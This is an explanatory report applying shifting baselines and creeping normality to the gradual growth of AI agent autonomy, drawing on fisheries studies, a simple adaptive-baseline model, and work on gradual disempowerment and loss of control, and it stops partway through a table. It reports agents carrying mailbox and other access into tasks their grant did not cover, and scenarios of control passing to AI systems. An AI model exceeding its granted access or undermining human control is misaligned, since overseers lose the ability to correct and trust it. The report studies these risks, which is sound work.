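# Shifting baselines, creeping normality and the gradual growth of AI autonomy

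## What the two ideas say, and what is claimed about AI

Shifting baseline syndrome is the loss of an older reference point as each generation, or each person over time, takes current conditions as normal. The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly named it in 1995. In the related idea of creeping normality, a term the geographer Jared Diamond popularized, fluctuations hide a slow trend, so people's sense of what is normal shifts without their noticing. Both ideas came from the study of fish stocks, forests and soils. Some writers on artificial intelligence now make a similar claim about AI systems that do more and more before any human checks them. They argue that users, engineers and officials may get used to each increase in autonomy and never notice how large the total increase has been.

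A baseline is the earlier state against which a person or institution judges whether something has changed. An angler who complains that the fishing is poor this year is using a baseline, even if he can't say which years it comes from.

### Pauly's one page

Pauly wrote the essay to fill a gap in a journal. In a 2017 interview with the marine conservation group Oceana, *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about “shifting baselines syndrome”*, he recalled that an editor had emailed him because somebody else had failed to deliver a one-page piece, and that he quickly wrote down what was in his head.

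In *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995), Daniel Pauly argued that his fellow fisheries scientists judge changes in a stock against its abundance when they started their careers. By the time the next generation starts work, the stock has shrunk, and they use the smaller stock as their baseline. If a stock halves during each of three successive careers, each generation correctly reports a loss of one half, but nobody reports the total loss of seven eighths.

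"Anecdotes", the first word of the essay's title, matters as much as the famous phrase. The evidence that could correct a baseline is old, and much of it is informal, such as an account of a fish bigger than any caught today or of a bay full of animals that no longer live there. Pauly, who regards these accounts as data, complained to Oceana that his colleagues dismissed them as anecdotes, while astronomers use the position of a star or an eclipse from Sumerian or Chinese documents. He also described what he called a presentist bias. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, he said, corrects its global catch figures for missing data in the present but not in the past, which makes a steep fall look like stability.

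The same error affects policy. US law requires fishery managers to rebuild depleted stocks, but according to Pauly they usually take the 1980s as the baseline, a decade when large foreign fleets fished off the American coast and some stocks had already collapsed. Managers can therefore meet their target while the sea is still depleted.

The mechanism doesn't require a loss, though. In the 1960s people put up with cigarette smoke in almost every enclosed public place, and their grandchildren can hardly imagine why. In this report, "recalibration" is a neutral word for any change in what a person counts as normal or acceptable, whether or not good evidence supports the change.

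### Two ways to forget

*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024), a review of 73 studies, defines the syndrome as a progressive change in accepted norms across generations. Other researchers use a wider definition with two forms, one across generations and one within a single lifetime.

In generational amnesia, newcomers never learn what came before them. A child who grows up under city lights and can count thirty stars thinks that is a normal night sky. In personal amnesia, people forget, or stop using, what they themselves once experienced. A man whose drive to work has grown from twenty minutes to forty over twenty-five years will say that the traffic was always bad. *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions*, a paper on Scottish conservation disputes, draws attention to the word "amnesia"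 because it implies that the loss is unconscious.

The two forms of amnesia require different evidence. Researchers can detect generational amnesia by comparing older people with younger ones, or veterans with beginners, as the studies in Soga and Gaston's review did. Personal amnesia is harder to detect because researchers must compare a person's recollection with an independent record of what happened.

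For AI, the personal form seems the more likely to apply. Agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as editing files or sending messages as well as answering questions, are so new that most of their users have lived through the whole change. The generational form could still apply if a year's intake of engineers counts as a "generation". *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) offers a similar hypothesis that older adults may meet AI with a settled distinction between persons and machines, while younger people have had talking assistants around them since childhood, so their criteria would need to change less. This is only a hypothesis, and it concerns whether people see a mind in the machine, not how much they let the machine do.

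### Diamond's noisy trend

Diamond's *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?* lists reasons why a society may fail to perceive a problem that has already arrived. The cause may be invisible, as when soil loses its nutrients under green vegetation, or the managers may live too far away. More commonly, wide fluctuations may conceal a slow trend. His main example is the warming climate. One summer is three degrees hotter than the last, the next is two degrees hotter again, and the one after that is four degrees cooler, so it takes a long time to make out the rise. Politicians, he says, call this "creeping normalcy". He kept that wording in his book *Collapse* (2005), but later accounts call it "creeping normality". Before the book came out, he had already used the idea to ask how Easter Islanders could have cut down their last tree.

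*Collapse* also uses the term landscape amnesia. Virginia Cooperative Extension's *Resources by Amber L. Parker* paraphrases it as people losing their knowledge of how the natural world once was, with each generation accepting a degraded environment as the status quo. This is the same as Pauly's idea, or very close to it.

Creeping normality in the strict sense is a different problem from shifting baselines, and each can occur without the other. Suppose a lake drops by exactly one centimetre a year, on a gauge that anyone can read. There is no noise in the trend, yet a family that moves to the shore in the fiftieth year will take the low lake for the normal lake, unless someone shows them something like an old photograph. A farmer who remembers thirty harvests perfectly may still be unable to tell a drying climate from a run of bad luck, because she needs a long average to see the trend.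 Diamond blurs the distinction a little by adding that the standard of normality creeps downwards along with the trend, and in practice the two problems probably do reinforce each other.

AI performance is also uneven, which makes it hard for users to see the trend. An agent might finish a hard job on Monday and botch an easy one on Tuesday.

### A ladder of AI autonomy

AI autonomy means how much an AI system does before a human decides or checks, and how consequential those actions are. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines it more narrowly, as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. It ranks agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. By that definition, a program that runs calculations in the background all day, with no access to anything else, is highly autonomous. Such a program is nearly harmless, which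 is why the broader definition also counts consequences.

A shorter scale of autonomy is enough for most purposes. Claude Code, the programming agent of the AI company Anthropic, has a setting close to each level. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* and its companion pages describe these settings.

| Rung | What stands between the system and the action | Closest setting in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
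| Suggesting | A person does the work; the system only proposes | Planning mode: reads files and drafts a plan, edits nothing |
| Acting after approval | A person says yes or no | Manual mode: stops before most file edits, system commands and network access |
| Acting under automated checks | Another program says yes or no | Auto mode: a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place |
| Acting unsupervised, in the extreme for hours | Nothing; a person sees the result later | Bypass mode: every tool runs without a prompt |

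*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy. A very capable agent that must ask before every action has little autonomy, so capability and autonomy need separate measures. The usual measure of capability in this debate is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model since superseded, had a time horizon of nearly five hours at a 50 percent success rate. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* cites that figure in its account of a usage study that Anthropic published in February 2026. Anthropic interpreted the results to mean that models could handle more autonomy than they exercised in practice.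 If so, people could give agents more autonomy without any new model.

### The claim, in four premises

The claim about AI has several versions. *The Comfort Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that each small hand-over to AI is convenient for users and that this convenience hides their cumulative loss of skill. This concern is part of a wider worry about people losing influence over their own societies piece by piece, known as gradual disempowerment. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a similar drift among people who supervise AI at work. The human first approves each action (in the loop), then watches a stream of actions (on the loop), and finally reads a summary afterwards (out of the loop).

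In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) apply a concept from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the 1986 *Challenger* disaster to AI developers. Normalisation of deviance is an organisation's gradual acceptance of anomalies that were unacceptable under its own earlier standard. They write that each generation of AI systems that a company releases without catastrophe "expands the implicit safety baseline for the next". They extend the point to oversight, arguing that the industry's current practice becomes the baseline when a technology is too young to have a mature standard. Their evidence is an analogy with three well-documented disasters, and they concede that such cases establish how the dynamics operate but not how often they end in failure.

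Put together, these versions come to four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI autonomy grows in small steps.
2. People judge each step against the recent state.
3. They forget the older state, or stop using it.
4. No event and no fixed measure restores it.

So no step looks alarming.

This is the argument of the boiling frog, the fable of the animal that stays in slowly heating water, divided into premises that can each fail separately. A sudden jump in what agents do would make premise 1 false. Premise 2 does not hold for a company that tests every new model against a fixed limit it wrote down years ago. A bad enough accident might make premise 4 false overnight. The conclusion concerns only how the steps look to people, and it would hold even if every step were a good idea.

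Premise 3 contains an "or" because people can have records of an earlier state and still not use them. In 2012 the UK's Joint Nature Conservation Committee set restoration goals for the Dogger Bank, a protected area in the North Sea. *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions* reports that the committee used only data from the previous ten years, although historical records show vast changes since the early nineteenth century. With AI, too, unused records seem a likelier problem than missing ones. Companies and users have far more records than any fisheries historian ever had, including logs, release notes and old versions of safety policies, but they may not consult them when making the next decision.

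### Not noticing, trusting and accepting

If an engineer approved every action of her coding agent last year and approves none this year, an observer who sees only her clicks cannot tell why she changed.

The engineer may not have noticed how much she has handed over. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of incidents with AI agents, contains 44 cases in which an agent's authority outgrew its original purpose. In 28 of them, the agent carried access from earlier tasks into later ones that the grant did not cover. For example, a user might let an agent into her mailbox to find one invoice, and months later the agent might still be reading her mail for unrelated jobs. Such failures rarely show in a single exchange, and a collection of incidents includes only the cases that somebody eventually spotted. A more direct test would be to ask the engineer what the agent could do a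 year ago and what she used to check, then compare her answers with the logs. If her answers are wrong, and she takes back some of the access after seeing the logs, she had not noticed how much the agent's role had grown.

Or she may have good reason to check less. Warranted trust is recalibration justified by a demonstrated gain in reliability. Anthropic's usage study offers a possible example: new users of Claude Code let about 20 percent of sessions run with full automatic approval, and the share rises with experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often when something seems unusual, which is consistent with a switch from approving each step to watching. The Decoder describes the rise in interruptions as slight and mentions that harder tasks and a better product may explain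 part of the trend. Users' confidence doesn't establish whether their trust is warranted. To settle that, we would need each version's error rate on comparable tasks, along with signs that users check less where errors have fallen and resume checking after a bad failure. Planting a few faults to see whether users still catch them would be an even better test.

The remaining possibility is that she knows what she has given up and does not mind. Users have to select the bypass setting, which Anthropic's documentation marks "use with caution". Yet a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Someone who turns off the prompts despite this warning has probably noticed that they are gone. People can also openly choose to limit autonomy. In *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), 448 software developers stated how much autonomy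 they would accept for particular tasks and why, and 74 percent of the 1,535 answers left the decisions with a human. The evidence for open acceptance consists of reasons given at the time by people who can correctly describe the earlier arrangement and still prefer the new one.

Diamond also distinguished between societies that fail to perceive a problem and those that perceive it but fail even to try to solve it. He places the second failure after the first in the sequence leading to disaster, and it is perhaps the most common. Montana's mining companies, for example, knew they were dumping copper and arsenic into rivers. By contrast, Vaughan's account of *Challenger* rejects the explanation sociologists call the amoral calculator, a manager who weighs the danger and proceeds anyway. The engineers had openly documented the erosion of the rocket's seals, recording every anomaly, but their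 standard for judging the anomalies had loosened.

Real cases will often be mixtures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* gives two causes for humans drifting out of the loop, and they fall on different sides of this distinction. One is complacency. People who oversee a system that is usually right, including experts, stop really checking it, and training does little to prevent this. The other is speed. An approval step slows down a machine that works in seconds, so managers remove it on purpose. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention when people are repeatedly asked to approve an AI system's actions, is also hard to place. An engineer who presses yes for the two-hundredth time that day may know that she has stopped reading but have no idea what she has just allowed.

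## Theory: when a slow change goes unnoticed

Whether a slow change escapes notice depends on how fast people's baselines move compared with what they are judging. An engineer whose sense of normal takes ten years to adjust will notice a change that takes one year, but she could miss almost any change if it adjusts within a week. A small model makes this comparison exact. Its numbers are invented, chosen only to keep the arithmetic easy.

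### A baseline that follows the level

Let x(t) be the level of whatever people are judging at step t, for example the number of actions an agent takes before anyone looks. Let b(t) be their baseline. At each step they compare the new level with the baseline they already had, b(t − 1). Then they move the baseline a fraction α of the way towards what they have just seen:

b(t) = b(t − 1) + α × [x(t) − b(t − 1)]

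An alarm sounds if the gap, x(t) − b(t − 1), exceeds a threshold θ. If α is 0, the baseline never moves, and if α is 1, people compare each step only with the one before. Economists have long used the same updating rule, called adaptive expectations, to describe how people forecast inflation.

Suppose the level and the baseline both start at zero and the level rises by g per step. At each step people move their baseline toward the level by a fraction α of the gap between the two, and the new rise adds g to the gap. The gap stops growing when these two amounts are equal, which happens when it reaches g/α.

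Now take g = 1, α = 0.2 and θ = 6.

| Step | Level | Gap from the moving baseline | Gap from a fixed baseline of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.4 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 | 4.0 | 7 (alarm) |
| 10 | 10 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.9 | 20 |

The gap from the moving baseline rises towards 5 and never sets off the alarm. After a hundred steps the level is 100, but a person with this baseline still sees it as only 5 units above normal. For someone who keeps the original baseline, the alarm goes off at step 7. A single jump of 7 at the start would also set it off immediately, even for the person whose baseline moves, although seven gradual steps raise the level just as far without setting it off for that person.

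That alarm is brief, though. If the level stays at 7 after the jump, then at the next step the baseline rises to 1.4, the gap falls to 5.6 and the alarm stops. People notice a sudden change, but the same adaptation soon makes them stop noticing it, so anyone who wants to use the alarm must act quickly.

In the model, a steady rise goes unnoticed as long as g is no more than α × θ, which here is 1.2 per step. At 1.3 per step, the alarm sounds at step 12. If g stays at 1 but people adapt half as fast, with α = 0.1, it sounds at step 9. Fairly small changes in the numbers can therefore reverse the result. The model shows that a large change can go unnoticed and under what condition, but we need evidence, including experiments on how people adapt, to determine whether AI meets that condition.

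The fluctuations Diamond describes can lead people to raise their threshold. If the level also fluctuates by 3 or 4 units, a person with a standing gap of 5 and a threshold of 6 will get repeated false alarms, and she will probably raise the threshold to avoid them. Raising it to θ = 10 increases the speed limit from 1.2 to 2 units per step. Noise can therefore let a faster trend go unnoticed without affecting anyone's memory.

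The alarm in this model responds to any change, good or bad. Some safeguards don't need a baseline. A rule that no agent may spend more than $100 without a human's approval works just as well if people have forgotten what agents used to do, as long as nobody changes the rule.

### When the level doubles

Many measures of AI grow in percentage terms, and people often judge changes in percentage terms too. In the nineteenth century, the physiologist Ernst Weber found that the smallest difference people can feel between two lifted weights is roughly a fixed share of the weight. So suppose the level grows by a factor r at each step, and people judge the ratio of the new level to their baseline, x(t)/b(t − 1).

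Once growth has gone on for a while, the baseline also grows by the factor r, but lags behind x(t). It therefore rises by (r − 1) × b(t − 1) per step. By the updating rule, this rise also equals α × [x(t) − b(t − 1)]. Setting the two expressions equal shows that the ratio x(t)/b(t − 1) settles at 1 + (r − 1)/α.

Suppose each step is a month and the level doubles every four months, which is close to recent estimates for AI time horizons. Then r is about 1.19, and with α = 0.2 the ratio settles at about 1.95. A person who becomes alarmed only when an AI system does more than twice what she is used to will never become alarmed, even though the level grows eightfold in one year and sixty-four-fold in two.

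The alarm stays silent here by a very narrow margin. With a threshold of 2, it stays silent only while monthly growth is no higher than α, and here growth is 19 percent and α is 20 percent. If the level doubled every three months instead, the ratio would approach 2.3 and the alarm would sound.

People who judge absolute differences eventually notice the change, though possibly late. The gap between the level and their baseline comes to just under half of the current level, so it also doubles every four months and eventually passes any fixed threshold. If the level and the baseline both start at 1 and the threshold is 6, they notice in month 15, when the level is more than thirteen times its starting value.

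It isn't obvious whether people judge increases in an AI agent's autonomy by ratio or by difference. Going from five minutes of unsupervised work to ten is a doubling, and so is going from eight hours to sixteen. Someone who thinks in ratios will see these as equal steps, while someone who thinks in differences won't mind the extra five minutes but may well object to the extra eight hours. Consequences such as money spent or files deleted come in absolute amounts, which should push people towards judging by difference at least some of the time. The doubling estimates measure capability, and people may extend the autonomy they grant much more slowly, which would be easier to miss.

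### When newcomers set the baseline

The baseline in fishery science shifts mainly because scientists retire and newcomers replace them. To model this, suppose that nobody ever adapts (α = 0) and that each newcomer takes the level on the day they enter as normal. If the level rises steadily by g per step, someone who arrived ten steps ago sees a gap of 10g, and the average gap across the group is g times the average time since entry.

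If careers last forty years and scientists are spread evenly across career stages, the average scientist has seen twenty years of change. But people have fished some of these waters for centuries, and no working scientist saw the earlier decline.

By the same arithmetic, ordinary staff turnover can't hide a change as fast as AI's. When a fish stock halves over each career, each generation sees a twofold change. With a doubling every four months, people working on AI would see a change that small only if their careers lasted four months. An engineer who keeps her entry baseline for two years has seen a sixty-four-fold rise.

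Very fast turnover could produce generational amnesia. In a company whose staff doubles every year, with nobody leaving, half the employees arrived within the past twelve months, but the median employee has seen the level grow eightfold. If a product's user base doubles every four months, half its users signed up within the past four months and have seen less than one doubling. Generational amnesia is therefore more plausible among the users of a product growing that fast than among the people who build it.

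When progress is fast, most other people can miss the size of the change only through personal amnesia, meaning that their own baseline has moved. The fishery case did not depend as heavily on personal amnesia.

### How much the AI arguments depend on perception

Writers who warn of a gradual loss of control over AI mostly base their arguments on incentives. They rely less on the idea that people fail to notice slow change than phrases such as "boiling frog" suggest.

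*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives perhaps the most developed version. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. AI that does the same work better or more cheaply removes that dependence. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits would resemble an oil state, which can be less responsive to its citizens because it does not depend on their taxes. Meanwhile, firms that insist on strict human oversight lose business to firms that don't, and states that rely on human officials and soldiers fear falling behind their rivals.

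None of this depends on anyone's baseline. Kulveit and colleagues raise the objection "wouldn't humans notice what's happening and coordinate to stop it?" and reply "Not necessarily", but their explanation is almost entirely about coordination rather than noticing. They argue that companies that grow rich by replacing people with AI can use the money to shape policy and public opinion, which weakens the institutions that might have restrained them.

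Perception plays a less prominent part in the argument. People might grow richer in absolute terms while their share of influence shrank, and the prosperity would mask the loss. In one simplified trajectory, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so a worker who judged by her pay would see improvement before the collapse. Kulveit and colleagues also think it is hard to appreciate how much human welfare depends on institutions needing people, because nobody has ever seen institutions that didn't.

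These obstacles make the change harder to notice, but they aren't shifting baselines. The worker is watching a measure that doesn't show the change. And no society has ever run without human labour, so there is no earlier example to forget, whereas a biologist can at least hope to find out what a bay looked like in 1850. The remedies in *Gradual Disempowerment* would still help against a moving baseline. They include measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much money these systems spend unsupervised. If statisticians began such a series now and kept the definitions the same, people in ten years would have a fixed starting point for comparison.

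Kasirzadeh (2024) refers to the boiling frog by name in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. She contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as an abrupt takeover by a superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which society cannot recover. In her thought experiment, set in 2040, manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic instability and violations of rights have been getting worse for years. A cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents, already unstable markets crash, distrust hampers the repairs, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

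The frog in the fable dies because it doesn't feel the heat, but people would have felt the changes that lead to Kasirzadeh's imagined 2040. By then, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and 0.1 percent of the population controls over 70 percent of the world's wealth. Her imagined society has lost the capacity to absorb a shock, and it could lose that capacity even if everyone saw it happening.

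She attributes risks that "accumulate unnoticed" to a division of labour in which some frameworks deal with social harms, others deal with catastrophes, and nobody adds the two together. Risks can go unnoticed in this way even if nobody forgets anything. Her remedy is a network of monitors for different sectors who share their data, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole system. In a footnote on where to set the critical thresholds, she recommends updating them regularly to reflect, among other things, "societal shifts". Some updating is unavoidable, since a threshold written for the chatbots of 2023 would be of little use for agents. But a threshold that follows society's own shifts is itself a moving baseline, and monitors who relied on it could fail to raise an alarm while risk rose steadily.

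*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is chiefly about deterrence between states, but it contains the passage that sounds most like creeping normality. It describes AI systems that begin by writing emails and go on to supervise departments and supply chains. People lose the skills they would need to take over again, and switching the systems off becomes as disruptive as shutting down a power grid. Control passes to the machines through "small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money.

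In this account, change comes in small steps, as in the boiling-frog argument, and people judge each step against the last. But a manager may do that because the current arrangement and the next step are the only options she has. If her competitors have moved on, she may be unable to afford the working arrangements of three years ago, however well she remembers them. Economists call this deciding at the margin, and it doesn't show that she has forgotten how things used to be. Hendrycks and colleagues make the economic pressure explicit when they argue that managers who refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind those who accept it.

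*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Achieving a goal takes a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, like a thermostat that reads the temperature, compares it with the target and turns on the heating. These cases fail at different steps of the loop. The worker misled by her rising wages has a sensing problem. The separate frameworks in Kasirzadeh's account each detect a part, but nobody decides about the whole. The manager senses and decides well enough, but competitive pressure prevents intervention.

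A shifted baseline fits none of these stages very well. It is like a thermostat whose thermometer and heating both work but whose target temperature has crept up. In Chin and colleagues' terms, it would belong with goal-setting, as a reset that nobody decided on. Better sensing alone may therefore do little to correct it. An engineer can have complete logs of everything her agent did this week and still miss a gradual change if she compares them only with last week's.

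### Would people put up with it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy criticises gradual scenarios. His main targets are Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group. He calls their scenarios technologically deterministic, meaning that technology drives events and society is passive. He argues that every feedback loop in these scenarios makes matters worse, and that the public looks on while its institutions decay.

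Jedlička has historical reasons to expect otherwise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on the use of AI, and other opponents have gone on hunger strike or tried to poison training data. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were. AI will also spread at different speeds. The European Union, China and the United States regulate it so differently that he thinks a single worldwide slide is unlikely. If he is right, people in the faster countries might also be able to use the slower ones as a baseline.

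Jedlička's central idea is the "social singularity". The term "singularity" usually refers to a threshold at which AI starts to transform everything. He thinks that the mere expectation of such a threshold could cause a social upheaval strong enough to redirect or stop the technology before it reaches it.

The adaptive-baseline model leaves this out because the people in it only look back, but it is easy to let them look ahead. If, with the earlier numbers, people compare their baseline with a forecast for ten steps later and believe the forecast, the gap is already 11 at the first step and they are alarmed immediately. The model also gives everyone the same threshold, whereas real people differ. Someone with a threshold of 3 would be alarmed from step 5 onwards, since her gap never falls below 3 again. If she is good at organising, it may matter less that her neighbours haven't noticed the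 change.

Both of the criticized accounts have answers. Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolt directly, and suggest that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it put real pressure on the government, and that it would need fewer human soldiers and police who might refuse orders. They also explain why a check on one system can weaken a check on another. For example, if the state redistributes the wealth that AI creates, citizens gain an income but come to depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Jedlička mentions the point about security forces but considers it peripheral to Kulveit and colleagues' account.

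The critique goes too far in charging that Kasirzadeh describes only harmful feedback. Her curve of rising risk zigzags to allow for local recoveries. Citizens in her account resist surveillance, although the government responds with more of it. She also asks, as an open question, how to tell when negative feedback can no longer contain an escalating process. The critique is stronger on a narrower point. Resistance never changes the outcome in either account, and neither explains convincingly why it should fail everywhere.

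Jedlička also acknowledges that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest erupted seemingly out of nowhere. He warns against survivorship bias, because societies' frequent escapes from technological traps in the past do not guarantee that they will escape this one. His argument is compatible with a long quiet period, so it challenges the premise that no event will restore the old baseline much more than the premise that baselines move.

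### Seeing the change and being unable to stop it

The machine-breakers of 1811 knew what power looms were doing to their trade, but the looms spread anyway. Their case points to the main alternative to shifting baselines as an explanation of growing AI autonomy, which is that people see the change but cannot stop it by acting alone.

In another example with invented payoffs, two software firms each decide whether to keep human approval of their agents' actions. If both keep it, each earns 3. If only one drops it, that firm works faster and earns 4 while its rival earns 1. If both drop it, each earns 2. A firm therefore earns more by dropping approval whether its rival keeps it (4 rather than 3) or drops it (2 rather than 1). So both drop it and earn 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they had before. This happens even if both firms remember perfectly how things were. They can face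 the same choice at every further step in autonomy and regret the result each time.

Kulveit and colleagues see this trap among countries. If some states give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least influence, so limits on AI would need international coordination. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a voluntary halt to fail for a related reason, because each side would fear that the other was continuing in secret and so would carry on too. Governments in that position are watching AI very closely.

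Forgetting and competition can look the same from the outside, because both would leave a log with fewer and fewer approvals. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) reports a distinction between active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines human control, and passive loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight for various reasons. Forgetting and competition would both count as passive loss.

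The two explanations predict different responses when people see an accurate record of the earlier state and nothing else changes. If baselines have shifted, the record should surprise people and change how they judge the present. In the model, restoring the original baseline at step 10 widens the gap from 4.5 to 10, which sets off the alarm. If the problem is collective action, people should already know most of what the record shows and carry on as before.

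If people don't react to the record, that would not prove the collective-action account, because people whose trust is warranted wouldn't react either. Asking managers which limits they would accept could distinguish the two. A manager caught in the trap should welcome a limit that binds every competitor and refuse one that binds only her own firm, while a manager content with the new arrangement has no reason to want either. The hardest case would be a firm where both explanations hold, since a manager who can't go back without losing ground to competitors also has little reason to open the old records.

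## Fishers, photographs and Easter Island

If people measure change from what they first saw, old and young people who use the same stretch of sea should disagree about how much it has changed. Researchers can check this by asking them, and most have asked fishers, whose living depends on noticing what is in the water.

### Three generations in the Gulf of California

The best-known test comes from north-western Mexico. In *Rapidly shifting environmental baselines among fishers of the Gulf of California* (2005), Sáenz-Arroyo, Roberts and colleagues surveyed 108 fishers from three generations in a region where fish populations had declined steeply for about sixty years. Compared with young fishers, old fishers named five times as many species that had once been abundant but were now depleted, and four times as many fishing sites that had once been productive.

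The researchers also compared the fishers' best single-day catches of Gulf grouper, a large reef fish. Old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many on their best day as young fishers had on theirs, and the trend accounted for 62 percent of the variation in best catches.

The grouper figure measures experience rather than belief. A young man whose record is two groupers may know that his grandfather once brought home fifty. Few young fishers appreciated that large species had ever been common, or that sites near the shore had ever been productive, and this is better evidence of a lost baseline. People who remembered those times were still alive, so the young fishers either hadn't heard their accounts or hadn't believed them.

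Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues also found no sign that the rate of loss had slowed for the younger generations. If species disappear at a constant rate, a man with fifty years at sea could name five times as many lost species as a man with ten, even if neither had forgotten anything he saw.

Studies elsewhere have found the same pattern. In *Fishers’ knowledge detects ecological decay in the Mediterranean Sea*, novices named an average of 2.5 depleted commercial species, experienced fishers 3.7 and veterans 5.4. The gap was wider for seabed invertebrates such as starfish and sea cucumbers, of which novices named an average of 0.6 and veterans 3.9. Every veteran named at least one. But years of experience explained only about 17 percent of the variation between fishers. In the experienced group, 40 percent said that no seabed invertebrate had declined, nearly the same share as the novices (46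 percent). A fisher's age is therefore only a rough guide to his baseline, and some experienced fishers had either not seen the change or not remembered it.

At Arraial do Cabo in Brazil, 73 percent of the older beach-seine fishers, who haul nets in from the shore, recognised one species of shark as overexploited, according to *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*. Beginners thought the shark had always been rare there. This mistake matters more than underestimating a decline, because people don't try to restore an animal they believe was never common.

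### The display boards at Key West

Photographs don't depend on memory. For decades, the crews of day-trip fishing boats at Key West, Florida, hung the day's largest fish on a board at the dock, both to award a small cash pool to the passenger with the biggest fish and to advertise the next trip. McClenachan (2009), in *Documenting Loss of Large Trophy Fish from the Florida Keys*, measured 865 fish in pictures that one professional photographer had taken between 1956 and 1985. In 2007 she photographed 410 more fish from the same two companies' boats. The boards were still the same height, so she used them to work out the lengths of the fish, then converted the lengths into weights with standard formulas.

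| Period | Fish measured | Mean length | Prominent on the boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956–1960 | 424 | 91.7 cm | Large groupers, 25% of fish |
| 1965–1979 | 400 | 90.0 cm | Permits and jacks, 26% |
| 1980–1985 | 41 | 59.5 cm | Grunts, about 27% of a small sample |
| 2007 | 410 | 42.4 cm | Snappers, 72% |

The average weight of a trophy fish fell 88 percent, from 19.9 kilograms to 2.3. The sharks photographed went from nearly two metres long to less than one, and those in the 2007 pictures were all immature.

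The mean length hardly changed between the late 1950s and the 1970s, although large groupers fell from 25 percent of the fish to 12. Other big fish had replaced them on the board. A captain who judged the fishing by the length of his trophies would have had no reason to worry for about twenty years, even with a perfect memory. Fishers in Brazil similarly switched targets as the top predators declined, and species they had once used only as bait became their main catch. Such substitution can hide a loss even from people whose baselines haven't shifted, because the substitute keeps the measure they are watching steady.

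Landing bans explain part of the later decline. Regulators banned the landing of two of the largest groupers, the goliath in 1990 and the Nassau in 1997, so those fish would have been missing from the 2007 boards no matter how many were in the water. McClenachan repeated the analysis without the protected species and still found a significant fall in size. The pictures from the early 1980s, before either ban, show none of the largest groupers, but they include only 41 fish, so that could be chance.

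The advertised price of a fishing trip stayed between $40 and $48 per person per day in 2007 dollars over the half-century, even as the fish got smaller. Government surveys from 1982 to 2006 show no significant change in the number of trips or in passengers per trip. McClenachan attributes this to a shifted baseline among recreational fishers.

She may be right, but she didn't ask any passengers. A visitor who goes out only once is paying for a day on the water and has no earlier trip to compare it with. Competition between boats and the cost of running them also affect the price. And a passenger who knew exactly what people caught in 1957 might still pay $45, because no boat can offer that catch today.

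Even the earliest pictures show a reef that people had already changed. Commercial crews had fished for its sharks in the 1930s and 1940s and for its large groupers since at least the 1880s. Jeremy Jackson, the oceanographer who supervised McClenachan's work, said in a Scripps Institution of Oceanography news item (Aguilera, 2009) that managers had mistaken the reef of the 1980s for a pristine one. His opinion is informed and matches Pauly's complaint about American fishery targets, but neither man was reporting a survey of managers.

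### A test with two conditions

In 2009, Sarah Papworth and colleagues proposed a stricter standard in *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*. Researchers must show that the environment changed, using evidence other than people's accounts. They must then show either that perceptions of the change differ by age or experience, which points to generational amnesia, or that people's memories contradict the record, which points to personal amnesia.

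Both conditions are necessary. Without an independent record, a gap between the perceptions of old and young people might mean only that the old are nostalgic. Researchers also need to compare those perceptions, because evidence that the fish declined doesn't show that anybody failed to notice.

Papworth's group applied the test in a Yorkshire village, where they could compare residents' impressions of common birds with ornithologists' counts. According to Soga and Gaston's summary in *Shifting baseline syndrome* (2018), younger residents were less aware than older ones of how the birds' numbers had changed over twenty years. Papworth's group also reported signs of personal amnesia. Birds suit this test unusually well because British volunteers have counted them for decades, and most people see them and have no financial interest in them.

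| Case | Independent evidence of change | Differences in perception | What it supports |
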